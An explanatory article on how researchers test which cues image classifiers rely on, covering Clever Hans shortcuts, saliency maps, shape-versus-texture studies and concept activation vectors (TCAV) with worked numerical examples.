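# Testing whether image classifiers rely on the same cues as people

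## What the test asks, and why heat maps do not answer it

An image classifier is a program that assigns a picture to one class from a fixed list, such as "horse" or "car". Developers usually judge a classifier by its accuracy on pictures that were not in its training data. A cue is any property of an image that a person or a model uses to decide what the image shows. Accuracy does not reveal which cues a classifier relies on, so researchers have built tests around semantic concepts, which are properties people can name, such as "striped", "red" or "female". These tests measure how much, if at all, such a property changes a classifier's output.

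*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) shows why accuracy is not enough. About a fifth of the horse photographs in PASCAL VOC 2007, a set of 9,963 photographs that researchers had long used to compare classifiers, carried a copyright tag near the bottom left corner. The tag had gone unnoticed for almost a decade, and one classifier had learned to identify horses by it. The classifier stopped reporting a horse when the researchers edited the tag out of a horse photograph, and reported one when they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow. Yet its average precision on horses (a measure of how well a classifier ranks the right pictures above the wrong ones) was 80.45%, close to the 81.60% of a neural network that relied on the horse and rider.

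Neural networks have the same weakness as that older type of classifier. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, built a COVID-19 detector on PubMedCLIP, a network that others had already trained on medical images. They combined 2,597 older X-rays from one source with 535 from a newer, more mixed collection. Balanced accuracy was 88.6%, but on the newer collection the detector raised a false alarm for 40% of the patients without COVID-19. The researchers attributed this to text printed on the X-rays.

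A cue like the tag or the printed text is a shortcut, meaning that it predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. Researchers also call reliance on shortcuts the Clever Hans effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to unrelated signals. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) describes models that rely on shortcuts as common in safety-critical medical tasks.

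In *Robust Semantic Interpretability*, Pfau, Young and colleagues (2021) pose two questions for people who inspect classifiers. The first is whether the model is systematically biased, meaning that it relies on an unwanted cue across a whole class of images and not just in one prediction. The second is whether it attends to the same cues as a person would. The two questions can have different answers, although the horse classifier fails on both counts.

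A cue may be unfair even if people use it too. A model that looks for breast cancer might rely on the patient's sex, as doctors do, because the disease is far more common in women. But Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023) warn in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* that such rules can increase errors on atypical patients, such as men with breast cancer.

A cue that people cannot see may also be valid. In *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, three experienced radiologists tried to identify patients' sex, age and race from 480 chest X-rays. Predictions based on a model's internal numbers were more accurate than theirs. Age affects the risk of many diseases, so signs of age that no radiologist can see may be a valid cue for a model to use, provided the link between age and disease holds among the patients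 it will serve.

### A very small network

A computer stores a picture as a grid of numbers. In a grey image, each pixel has a value from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and a colour image needs three such grids, for red, green and blue (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*). A colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels is therefore 3,072 numbers. The example classifier in the Stanford course CS231n (2025) turns those numbers into ten scores, one per class.

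A neural network does this in stages called layers. Each unit in a layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up and passes the sum through a simple function. In an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, a sum of −2.0 becomes 0.12. A layer's activations are the numbers it outputs for a given image. Training adjusts the weights until the final scores fit the labels.

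Suppose a toy network has to choose between horse, car and boat. For one photograph, its second-to-last layer puts out three activations: 0.5 for a horse-like outline, 1.0 for lettering in the corner and 0.8 for daylight. (Real layers have hundreds or thousands of activations, and few of them stand so neatly for something with a name.) The network computes its horse score as

horse score = 1 × outline + 1.5 × lettering + 0 × daylight = 0.5 + 1.5 + 0 = 2.0

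and, to keep things simple, the car score is always 1.0 and the boat score always 0. These raw class scores are called logits. The softmax function turns them into probabilities: raise the constant *e* (about 2.718) to the power of each score, then divide each result by the total. Here that gives 7.39, 2.72 and 1, so the probability of "horse" is 7.39 / 11.11, or 0.67. Now erase the lettering. The horse score drops to 0.5, the probability of "horse" to 0.31, and "car" wins with 0.51. This is the copyright tag in miniature.

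The gradient of a score lists how fast the score changes as each of its inputs changes. The gradient of the horse score with respect to the three activations is (1, 1.5, 0), so raising the lettering activation by 0.1 raises the score by 0.15. These rates are constant in the toy example, but in a real network, where many layers lie between the activations and the score, they hold only for very small changes around the given image.

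A class's probability can also change when its logit does not. If a change to the picture raised the car logit from 1.0 to 2.0 and left the horse logit the same, the probability of "horse" would fall from 0.67 to 0.47. So a claim that a concept "affects the prediction" is incomplete until one knows whether the test measured logits or probabilities.

### Three things people call bias

"Bias" can mean that a model relies on a shortcut, that its output changes with a protected attribute such as gender or race, or that it makes more errors on one group of people than on another. People easily confuse these meanings, and a test for one can miss the others. The copyright tag is a shortcut unrelated to any group of people. The breast cancer model is sensitive to sex, but sex is not a shortcut under the definition above because it has a real connection to the disease.

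Unequal error rates are the hardest to interpret because several causes can produce them. Brown and colleagues tested one cause, shortcut learning, by training 125 versions of a model that encoded different amounts of information about patients' age and checking whether the versions with more age information were less fair. Since age has a real link to many diseases, they counted its use as a shortcut only where it harmed fairness without much improving accuracy. On chest X-rays they had selected so that older patients more often had fluid around the lungs, age information and unfairness were strongly linked (absolute rank correlation 0.67). In the skin data, acne patients were on average 18.6 years younger than the rest, and the model missed more acne in older patients. But unfairness was not clearly linked to age information there (0.18, *p* = 0.07), and Brown and colleagues conclude that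 shortcut learning does not appear to be the cause.

That conclusion is slightly stronger than the numbers support. On the original, unselected X-rays the correlation was only 0.22, yet they still counted that as a shortcut. The acne result is better read as showing no clear sign of a shortcut.

*Encoding Versus Linear Use of Patient Characteristics in Chest X-Ray Foundation Models* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2026) supports the same conclusion with more recent evidence from a larger dataset of 230,697 X-rays from 60,518 patients. Kim and colleagues scored each classifier by its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. AUROC differed between racial groups by 0.069 on average. When they removed the information about race that a linear classifier could use, the gap in the six models they tested went from 0.071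 to 0.070, so something else produced the gap. A classifier can still use race as a shortcut, as Brown and colleagues found in one for enlarged hearts. Both results can be true because Brown and colleagues retrained their networks, while Kim and colleagues left the networks unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on top.

### What a heat map shows

The usual tool for finding out what a classifier relies on is the saliency map, a heat map that marks the pixels or regions that most affected a prediction. The simplest kind works backwards through the network from the score for a class, such as "horse", to find the gradient, which is how fast that score changes with each pixel value. A colour pixel has three values, so the method combines the three rates into one size and shades the pixel accordingly. Grad-CAM, a common variant that Birchfield also covers, stops at a late layer, where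 the activations form a stack of coarse grids over the picture. It weights each grid by the average gradient of the class score, adds the grids up, drops the negative values and stretches the result to the size of the picture.

Layer-wise relevance propagation, the method that exposed the copyright tag, instead splits the network's score into shares, one per pixel, that add up to the whole. By contrast, when Lapuschkin and colleagues made gradient maps for a network that plays the video game Breakout, the area around the ball lit up more than the ball, because a ball in that area would have changed the network's score most.

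It is also unclear which question a given map answers. Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Rethinking Saliency Maps* that "why husky?" and "why husky and not shih-tzu?" call for different maps. Fur texture, for example, may distinguish a husky from a shih-tzu but not a dog from a cat. Some maps may not depend much on the model, since many methods produce similar heat maps even after the model's weights are randomized, according to the overview *xAI-CV* (2025).

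Even if the map is faithful, it only shows a location. That was enough to identify the copyright tag because the tag had a patch of the picture to itself. If the heat falls on a horse's flank, the cue could be the brown colour, the texture of the coat or the outline of the body, which all occupy the same pixels. A scanner's contrast setting is even harder to identify because it affects every pixel, which leaves no region to mark. Pfau and colleagues' main complaint is that saliency methods do not address textures, colours or genders.

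Each heat map also covers only one image, so finding a systematic bias across a whole class means looking at many maps and spotting the pattern. Lapuschkin and colleagues call this laborious and hard to scale. In their own study, the neural network that had passed the horse test recognised aeroplanes partly by the padding added at the edges of pictures to make them square. They missed this when they inspected heat maps for all 20 classes by hand, and found it only when they had a computer group the maps.

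Viewers may also read their own concepts into a heat map. *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match* (Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues, 2023) describes a clinician who sees heat over fat deposits in a liver and concludes that the model has learned to detect fatty liver. The map only marked some pixels, and the clinician supplied the concept from their own knowledge of the condition. A 2018 study suggests that this worry is real. The developers of the concept test TCAV showed saliency maps to 50 people, who did little better than guessing at which cue a model relied on.

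Cinà and colleagues propose semantic match to fix this last fault. Before looking at the heat maps, the viewer writes down a hypothesis in the form "if A, then B". For instance, if a road picture contains a pedestrian and a zebra crossing, then at least 80% of the heat falls inside a box around the crossing. The viewer can then count how often B holds among the pictures where A does. This count treats 79% of the heat as a failure and 81% as a success, so they add two measures. The first takes a reference picture that fits the hypothesis and computes the median distance between its map and all the others. If the box holds 40% of the heat in one picture and 10% in another, the distance is 0.3. A small median means that the model behaves much the same way across the pictures. The second measure is the AUROC from using those distances to predict which pictures fit the hypothesis.

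They tried this on a network that judged whether a red shape was big or small compared with the other shapes in the picture. It was right 91.5% of the time, but the red shape received a small share of the heat throughout. Even combined with the biggest and smallest shapes, which determine the right answer, it mostly received less than half of the heat. Cinà and colleagues conclude that the network relied on spurious cues. For a second network, which detected vehicles in photographs with 87.6% accuracy, the vehicles received a substantial share of the heat, as one would hope.

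The conclusion about the shapes network may be premature, because the measure ignores whether a pixel's contribution is positive or negative. Faint noise over a large background can therefore add up to a large share of the total. The paper acknowledges that the procedure assumes the heat map is faithful to the model. The procedure also needs a hypothesis, so it cannot help find a shortcut nobody suspects. Because a box specifies only a location, semantic match can confirm that the heat is on the horse, but not whether colour, texture or shape mattered there.

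### Encoded is not the same as used

To test for colour or texture directly, we have to look at the activations, but we can then make the different mistake of assuming that the network uses every concept it encodes. The toy network encodes daylight, since its daylight activation shows whether a photograph is of a daytime scene. But the weight on daylight is zero, so the network doesn't use it to score horses, and the horse score would be the same at midnight.

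*α-TCAV* (Schnoor, Said and colleagues, 2026) gives separate tests for whether a network encodes a concept and whether it uses that concept. The first trains a simple classifier on the network's activations and measures how well it separates images with the concept from images without it. The second measures how the class score responds when the activations move in the direction of the concept.

Research on medical images has often had only the first kind of evidence. *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* reports that disease classifiers carry information about age, race and sex, and argues that this leads to gaps in fairness. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) were more careful in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models*, calling it unclear how one could establish that a model uses the information. Their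 caution looks right, given what Brown and colleagues found when they compared models that carried about the same amount of information about age, enough to guess it to within roughly nine years. Performance differed by about 47% per decade of patient age in models trained on skewed data, compared with about 1.6% in models trained on balanced data.

Kim and colleagues found that how strongly networks encoded an attribute was a poor guide to how much they used it. A simple classifier could predict a patient's sex from the networks' activations with an AUROC of 0.942, yet removing that information lowered the AUROC for detecting disease by less than 0.001. Heart failure was harder to predict (0.774), but removing information about it lowered the disease-detection AUROC by 0.018, the largest drop among the 24 attributes tested.

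Two things limit that result. The removal was linear, and a more flexible classifier could still recover sex afterwards with an AUROC of 0.97. Kim and colleagues also retrained the disease classifier after each removal, so it could have learned to use a substitute for the removed information. A drop near zero therefore shows that a classifier can classify disease without relying on sex, but not that the original classifier made no use of it. Testing that requires keeping the model fixed, changing the concept and measuring the change in output.

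## Establishing which cues people use

To show that a model "uses the same cues as people", testers need to know which cues people use as well as how the model responds to them. They can get evidence about people by running experiments on observers, looking up the criteria that experts have written down, or trusting their own judgement.

An experiment shows what a particular group of people did with particular pictures, often under unusual conditions such as a glimpse of a fifth of a second. Written criteria, such as those doctors use for eye disease or dermatologists for skin cancer, show what a profession has agreed should count. They suit a model that does the same job, though they do not prove that every doctor follows them. The tester's own judgement requires no extra research, and it is enough to reject a cue like the copyright tag, since people clearly do not recognise horses by lettering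 in a corner. It is much weaker support for a claim that people could not have seen a cue the model used.

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, found that people can often tell how a network classified a "fooling" image, although other researchers had often assumed that no person would see such images the way the machine did. They showed 200 people 48 of these images, odd patterns that a network called AlexNet classified as familiar objects such as a bagel or a pinwheel. Each image came with the network's label and a random one, and people were asked which label the machine had chosen. They were right 74% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

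People can also be wrong about which parts of a picture help them. *Interpretability is in the eye of the beholder*, by Müller, Thoß and colleagues, describes a 2019 experiment in which volunteers ranked 50 segments of a scene by how much each mattered for identifying it. The volunteers favoured the main object over its surroundings. A second group saw the segments one at a time and needed fewer of them to name the scene when a network, rather than the first group, had set the order. So it is safer to watch what people do with pictures than to ask them what they look for.

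### Shape against texture

For several years the standard view was that people recognise objects by shape and networks recognise them by texture. This view came largely from *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018), which compared people with four convolutional neural networks (CNNs). CNNs slide small pattern detectors across a picture. All four had been trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes.

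The researchers started with 160 photographs of objects on a white background, ten for each of 16 categories such as cat, car and bottle. They added 48 pictures of textures, three per category, such as a patch of elephant skin or many bottles packed together. All four networks classified every picture correctly. A style-transfer algorithm, which repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, then combined the photographs and textures into 1,280 images, including a cat with the skin of an elephant.

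Ten people saw each image briefly and clicked on one of 16 icons. Their instructions were neutral and told them that there was no right or wrong answer. The score leaves out every answer that matches neither cue:

shape share = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers)

A network that gave 200 shape answers, 300 texture answers and 500 others would have a shape share of 40%, because the others are not counted. People had a shape share of 95.9%, compared with 42.9% for AlexNet, 31.2% for GoogLeNet, 22.1% for ResNet-50 and 17.2% for VGG-16. Ten other people still leaned substantially towards shape after the researchers told them to ignore it and click on the texture.

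The networks' reliance on texture came more from their training images than from their design. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the ImageNet images in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the class, and retrained ResNet-50 on them. The network's shape share rose from 22% to 81%.

### Taking one cue away

Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, found three faults in this design. The texture pictures also contained colour and bits of outline. Style transfer spread the texture over the background as well as the object, so it covered more of the image than the shape did. The icons people clicked on were silhouettes, which may have nudged people towards shape.

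Their own experiment removed one cue at a time and measured the remaining accuracy. They used 800 photographs from 16 categories. To disrupt global shape (the overall layout of an object), they cut each picture into a 3 by 3 grid and shuffled the pieces. A 6 by 6 grid also broke up local shape, such as the outline of an ear or a wheel. A filter that smooths fine detail but keeps edges reduced the texture, and conversion to grey removed the colour. Twenty people took part, choosing from an alphabetical list of names instead of icons.

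The table shows the remaining accuracy as a percentage of accuracy on the untouched photographs. CLIP is a network trained to match pictures to their captions.

| Cue suppressed | People | ResNet-50, basic training | ResNet-50, modern training | CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global shape | 96.5 | 83.2 | 94.3 | 95.9 |
| Local shape | 76.3 | 27.6 | 61.8 | 75.8 |
| Texture | 97.9 | 79.5 | 86.7 | 94.9 |
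| Colour | 99.9 | 92.4 | 94.8 | 98.4 |

Burgert and colleagues conclude that CNNs rely mainly on local shape and have no built-in bias towards texture.

The two experiments can disagree because they measure different things. Suppose a toy network scores each animal as 2 × texture + 1.9 × shape. Given a cat with elephant skin, it scores 2.0 for elephant and 1.9 for cat, so it always answers "elephant" and its shape share is zero. Smoothing away the fur in an ordinary photograph of a cat still leaves a cat score of 1.9, far above the score for any other animal, so the network loses no accuracy. It would therefore appear completely biased towards texture in a cue-conflict test, even though a suppression test would show that it can do without texture.

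The two groups also define texture differently. Geirhos and colleagues counted a crowd of bottles as a texture, although each bottle has a shape. Burgert and colleagues use the word only for repetitive patterns and fine surface detail, so they may consider some of what Geirhos and colleagues called texture to be local shape.

The claim in the newer title goes a little too far, though. By Burgert and colleagues' own measurements, a smoothing filter like the one they used left about half of the texture in place, while the 6 by 6 shuffle left less than a fifth of the shape. The basic ResNet-50's figures of 79.5% and 27.6% therefore come from removing unequal amounts of the two cues. It is safer to compare people with networks on the same altered pictures. When texture was reduced, the basic ResNet-50 lost a fifth of its accuracy while people lost 2%, so the network depended on texture more than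 people do, even if texture was not its main cue.

Later work has found more problems with the 2018 images. For *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 88 people to identify the shapes and textures in samples of the images. Agreement between people was 0.73 for shape but only 0.29 for texture, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The researchers also point out that the score doesn't show how well a model recognises either cue, because a model that gives 8% shape answers and 2% texture answers has the same shape share as one that gives 80% and 20%.

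Their replacement test has 6,000 images from 20 classes that people recognise mainly by shape or mainly by texture. It scores a model by where the right label comes in its full ranking, so second place earns 1/2 and tenth place 1/10. ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49 on this test, almost balanced between texture and shape, compared with 0.77 on the 2018 images. Six larger networks from two families, OpenCLIP and DINOv2, all favoured shape. *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026) reports a similar shift towards shape in networks trained with language guidance.

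A human-like shape share is still poor evidence of a human-like strategy. Researchers had attributed the high shape share of Imagen, an image generator that can also be used as a classifier, to its generative training. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (2026) attributes it instead to Imagen's small input images, which at 64 by 64 pixels lack fine texture. Blurring the input to a standard ResNet-101 raised its shape share to 0.8 with no retraining. Some researchers have changed their wording accordingly. *The Shape of Events* (2026) cites Burgert and colleagues and describes its own cue-conflict result as a shift in preference, without claiming that the model relies less on texture.

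### Meaning against appearance

Shape and texture are both visual cues, but people also group objects by what they know about them. In *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2025) tested whether networks do the same. They used "semantic" more narrowly than the earlier part of this account does, counting "animal-related" as semantic but "round" and "green" as visual.

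The human data were 4.7 million answers to an odd-one-out task covering 1,854 objects. Each time, a person saw pictures of three objects and picked the one least like the others. VGG-16 cannot do this task directly, so the researchers derived its choices from the activations in its second-to-last layer for 20 million sets of three pictures. For each pair in a set, they multiplied the matching activations and added up the products, which gives a large sum when the same units are active for both pictures. They treated the pair with the largest sum as the most similar and the remaining picture as the odd one out.

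An algorithm then searched for a short list of properties, or dimensions, that could predict the choices. Each object gets a weight of zero or more on every dimension, so a fire engine might score high on "red" and "vehicle" and zero on "food". The algorithm found 68 dimensions for people and 70 for the network. Two raters, who did not know which list a dimension came from, labelled each one as visual, semantic, mixed or unclear. They agreed 82% of the time, and a third rater settled the rest.

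The human dimensions were mainly semantic, while the network's were mainly visual or mixed. Four other networks showed the same tendency, although it was weaker in CLIP. The overall patterns of similarity between objects were moderately correlated between people and the network (0.55), and the correlation for the best-matched pairs of dimensions reached 0.80.

Even a network dimension that matched a human one well could be misleading. One dimension looked animal-related, and the usual checks, including heat maps and artificially generated pictures, suggested that dimensions like it were coherent. But a direct comparison with the human version showed that it gave very low values to some pictures of animals and high values to cages and mesh. In any test that gives a human name to a concept found inside a network, the name may fit the clearest examples and fail on others.

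Mahner and colleagues also removed dimensions one at a time to find which mattered most for each choice. People and the network often picked the same odd one out but relied on different dimensions to do so. But judging similarity is a different task from naming an object, and the researchers accept that people may rely on mostly visual information when they recognise something. The study is good evidence that networks organise objects differently from people, but weaker evidence about which cues either uses to classify a photograph.

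### Where people and networks look

In the online game *ClickMe*, players click on the parts of a picture that they find informative for recognising the object. Averaging their clicks gives a human saliency map that can be compared with a classifier's. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) notes that these human maps mostly cover the object rather than its surroundings, and favour its "front" or "face".

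*Harmonizing the object recognition strategies of deep neural networks with humans* (2022) compared the human maps with maps from networks trained to classify ImageNet photographs. The score is a rank correlation, which is high when the same places rank as important in both maps. It is divided by the agreement between people, so a network that scores 1 matches people as well as they match each other. Among networks more accurate than one called DenseNet121, the match with people got worse as accuracy rose. Adding a term to training that penalised differences from the human maps improved the match.

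Müller and colleagues point out that, in general, when a heat map poorly matches the regions people consider important, the network may be using unsuitable regions, the heat map may misrepresent the network, or people may be mistaken about which regions matter. A good match is also ambiguous, because the network and people may use different cues in the same region.

### Whether human cues are the right standard

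A cue that people do not use may still be a real signal, as with the signs of age in X-rays or texture in ordinary photographs. Geirhos and colleagues tested a network that could only use patches of 9 by 9 pixels, far too small to show the shape of most objects. The right ImageNet class was still among its top five guesses 70% of the time.

The useful cues also change with the task. Burgert and colleagues repeated their suppression test on networks for medical and aerial images. Removing colour substantially reduced performance on most of the medical collections. Removing texture did the same on all five aerial collections, where classes such as fields and residential areas are close to being textures. Doctors use colour too. The finding that people go by shape concerns everyday objects, so a tester who applied it to skin disease would be judging the model by the wrong human standard.

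There may be no single human standard to compare models against. *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative* (Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of about 0.39 for how consistently people make errors on the same distorted pictures, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. It makes little sense to require a model to agree with people more than they agree with each other.

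People have biases too. Müller and colleagues mention that viewers tend to look at the centre of a picture and at striking details irrelevant to the task. Social prejudice is a more serious problem. If people guess someone's job partly from their gender, a model that does the same will pass a test of whether it uses human cues.

One counterargument is that the cues people use tend to stay reliable when conditions change. In Burgert and colleagues' experiment, people kept a larger share of their accuracy than any of the 12 networks, whichever cue was missing. Geirhos and colleagues found that adding repainted pictures to the training data lowered ResNet-50's error score from 76.7 to 69.3 on images with noise, fog and other corruptions that were not in the training data.

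Greater reliance on shape doesn't seem to explain that improvement, because the network trained only on repainted pictures had the 81% shape share but scored 77.3, slightly worse than the ordinary network. Burgert and colleagues also cite work in which neither a shape bias nor a texture bias reliably predicted how well a model performed on new kinds of pictures. People may be robust because they can use other cues when one fails, so a network that copies just one of those cues might not gain the same benefit.

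The better argument for human cues is that people can check them. If a model classifies a mole as suspicious because of its uneven colour, a doctor can look at the mole and disagree. If people can't see a cue, they can only check it statistically, and they have to repeat the check whenever the patients or the scanner change. This justifies scrutinising non-human cues more closely, but not banning them. Human cues such as gender need checking too.

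## Representing a concept inside the model and scoring a class

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017) introduced Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV) in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* and presented it at a conference in 2018. TCAV is now the standard way to find a concept among a network's activations and measure how a class score responds to it. It works on a trained classifier without retraining it. The tester can choose any concept, even one absent from both the classifier's labels and its training data.

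### The procedure

Suppose a tester wants to know whether a network uses stripes to recognise zebras. They collect a concept set made up of photographs of striped things and random photographs for comparison. They run all the photographs through the network and record the activations at one layer. Each photograph becomes a point in a space with one dimension per activation.

Next they train a linear classifier on those points. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds the results and labels a point "striped" if the sum is above a threshold. The points where the sum equals the threshold form a flat boundary between the two groups. The weights define a direction in the space, at right angles to the boundary and pointing to the striped side. This direction, scaled to a length of 1, is the concept activation vector, or CAV.

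The tester then takes a set of zebra photographs and works out the concept sensitivity of each one. Write *a* for the photograph's activations at the chosen layer, *v* for the CAV, and *h* for everything the later layers do to turn activations into the zebra logit. The sensitivity is the rate at which the logit rises as the activations move along the CAV:

sensitivity = limit, as ε shrinks to 0, of [*h*(*a* + ε*v*) − *h*(*a*)] / ε = gradient of *h* at *a* · *v*

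The dot means that one multiplies the matching entries of the two lists and adds up the products. The last step is to count:

TCAV score = number of the class's images with a sensitivity above 0 / number of the class's images

Here is an invented example with only two activations, a CAV of (0.6, 0.8) and five zebra photographs.

| Photograph | Gradient | Calculation | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
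| 1 | (1, 0.5) | 0.6 + 0.4 | 1.0 |
| 2 | (0.5, −0.2) | 0.3 − 0.16 | 0.14 |
| 3 | (−1, 0.5) | −0.6 + 0.4 | −0.2 |
| 4 | (0.2, 0.1) | 0.12 + 0.08 | 0.2 |
| 5 | (−0.1, 0.3) | −0.06 + 0.24 | 0.18 |

Four of the five sensitivities are positive, so the TCAV score is 0.8. A score near 1 means that the concept raises the model's output for the class on almost every image of that class, and a score near 0 usually means that it lowers it. A score around 0.5 means that the concept has no consistent effect. Because any two sets of images will yield some CAV, Kim and colleagues repeat the procedure with new random photographs, typically 500 times, and keep only results that pass a significance test.

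### What the score leaves out

The score depends only on the sign of each sensitivity, so it measures how consistently a concept pushes the model towards a class but not how strongly. In the example, a sensitivity of 0.14 counts as much as one of 1.0. If the third photograph had a sensitivity of −2 instead of −0.2, the average sensitivity would drop from 0.26 to −0.10, but the score would still be 0.8.

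The TCAV score also doesn't distinguish between no effect and a negative effect, as Schnoor and colleagues point out in *α-TCAV*. The toy network from the start of this account ignores daylight when it scores horses. Its sensitivity to a CAV that points along its daylight activation would be exactly 0 for every horse photograph, so the TCAV score would be 0, the same as for a concept that lowers the horse score in every photograph.

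A small nonzero sensitivity can change sign with the tester's choice of images, because the CAV depends on them. If a different batch of random photographs gave a CAV of (0.96, 0.28), the fifth photograph's sensitivity would go from 0.18 to −0.012, and the score would fall from 0.8 to 0.6.

Wenkmann and Garreau (2026), in *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, varied the number of random examples from 10 to 300 and computed 50 CAVs at each size. Using ten times as many random examples cut the variance of the CAVs to about a tenth, but in most settings the TCAV scores did not stabilize. The researchers attribute this to borderline images, which can flip from positive to negative however precise the CAV is. They recommend computing several CAVs, each from a modest number of random images, and averaging the scores.

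Schnoor and colleagues prefer to use all the images for a single CAV and replace the yes-or-no count with a smooth curve. A large positive sensitivity then counts as nearly 1, a large negative one as nearly 0, and one close to zero as about a half. With a fairly steep version of their curve (the normal distribution function applied to five times the sensitivity), the example scores 0.71 with the original CAV and 0.66 with the other one, a much smaller change than the drop from 0.8 to 0.6 under the yes-or-no count. The method adds a setting, the steepness, for which they derive two principled values. Scores from studies that set the steepness differently are hard to compare.

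Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, average the sensitivities instead of using the count. To test this, they trained copies of a model that takes both text and images on artificial pictures where a feature, such as red versus green, predicted the label to a known degree. They then compared the average sensitivity with how the output changed when they changed the feature. The overall correlation was 0.53, and it was above 0.6 for six of the eight pairs of features. The method failed on the other two pairs, left versus right and top versus bottom, where a saliency map would have worked well.

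Another experiment tested whether the average sensitivity reflects what the model does or only what occurs together in the test pictures. One feature counted against the label during training but tended to appear with it in the test pictures. The average sensitivity had the correct sign for that feature in 92% of 60 models, compared with 18% for a method that only correlated features with the model's outputs.

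Averaging the sensitivities can hide a concept's influence. If a concept strongly raises the class score for half the images and lowers it equally for the other half, its average sensitivity is zero. It seems best to report the average alongside the share of images with positive sensitivity, or to show all the sensitivities.

### Choosing the images

Kim and colleagues took some concept images from labelled collections and found others with a search engine, using just 30 search results per concept in one test. Broden, a labelled collection that many testers use, has about 50 images for a typical concept, according to Wenkmann and Garreau. *FastCAV* (Schmalwasser, Penzel and colleagues, 2025) recommends at least 60, because the linear classifier stayed accurate above that number in the three networks tested. *LG-CAV* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) also found that CAVs made from few images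 were of low quality. Thirty images from a search engine are probably enough for a first look but weak evidence for a public claim that a model is biased. Images from a search also tend to have more in common than the concept. If most of the "striped" pictures show shirts, the CAV may partly represent shirts, a problem known as entanglement.

The negative images matter as much as the positive ones, because a CAV represents the difference between the two. Random photographs are easy to collect, but Schnoor, Tiomoko and colleagues (2025) warn in *Concept activation vectors* that a CAV can depend strongly on the rather arbitrary choice of negative images. If the striped pictures are close-ups of fabric and the random ones are mostly landscapes, the CAV will include "close-up" and "indoors" as well as "striped".

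One remedy is to choose negatives that differ from the positives in the concept and little else. To get a CAV for the copyright tag, a tester could compare the horse photographs that have the tag with horse photographs that don't. Both groups then contain the real features of a horse, so the CAV should not encode them. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* notes that this only holds if both groups represent the class well enough. If most of the tagged photographs show horses jumping fences, the CAV will encode the fences too.

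Kim and colleagues extend this idea with relative CAVs, which compare a concept directly with related ones. Concepts such as brown hair and black hair tend to have similar CAVs when the negatives are random, which makes their effects hard to tell apart. For a relative CAV, the tester trains the linear classifier on brown hair against black hair. To compare stripes with two other textures, the tester uses striped images as the positives and dotted and meshed images together as the negatives.

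A relative score of 0.9 for stripes means that moving from the other textures towards stripes raises the zebra logit in 90% of the photographs. Stripes might still lower the logit when measured against random images. For example, if stripes had a sensitivity of −0.1 against random images for some class and dots had one of −0.5, stripes would get a positive relative sensitivity only because the sensitivity for dots is more negative.

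### Choosing the layer

The linear classifier's accuracy on new images roughly indicates where in the network a concept is available. Kim and colleagues found that accuracy was high at every layer for simple concepts such as colours, but rose towards the output for objects and people. This fits the usual view that early layers detect edges and patches and later layers combine them. A tester who looks for "female" in an early layer may find nothing, even if the network uses it in a later one.

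The second-to-last layer is an appealing place to test concepts because it is the closest to the decision, but in many networks a TCAV score there can only be 0 or 1. All that remains after this layer is a weighted sum for each class, so the gradient is the same for every image, and so is the sensitivity to a concept. A score of 1 therefore shows only that this sensitivity is positive and should not be read as overwhelming evidence. *TextCAVs* (Nicolson, Gal and Noble, 2024) uses the constant gradient to test concepts without any images of the class, and ranks the concepts by the size of the sensitivity.

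Since scores vary from layer to layer, testers should choose their layers before seeing the results or report the scores for every layer. Otherwise it is too easy to pick the layer with the most appealing result.

### Computing the vector

The original TCAV software uses a support vector machine by default, a linear classifier that places the boundary where the gap between the two groups is widest. Logistic regression, another common choice, turns a weighted sum of the activations into a probability and adjusts the weights to fit the labels. Both methods set the weights to separate the groups. *Navigating Neural Space* (Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) shows that the direction that best separates the groups can differ from the direction in which the concept changes the activations.

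A concept activation vector (CAV) can differ from the direction in which the concept changes a network's activations. Suppose stripes raise the first activation, while brightness raises the first and second equally. A linear classifier recognises stripes best by subtracting the second activation from the first, which cancels the brightness. Its weights are (1, −1), so the CAV, scaled to length 1, is about (0.71, −0.71). But adding stripes to a picture changes only the first activation, so the true direction is (1, 0). Now take a class whose logit depends only on the second activation, with a gradient of (0, 1). Stripes have no effect on this class, yet the CAV gives a sensitivity of −0.71.

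A simpler recipe avoids this mistake: average the activations of the concept images and subtract the average of the negatives. Brightness then drops out, provided that the two sets are equally bright on average. If the striped photographs are brighter than the others, the brightness stays in. Two recent methods come down to this recipe when each image either has the concept or lacks it:

PatternCAV = mean of concept images − mean of negatives

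FastCAV = mean of concept images − mean of all images

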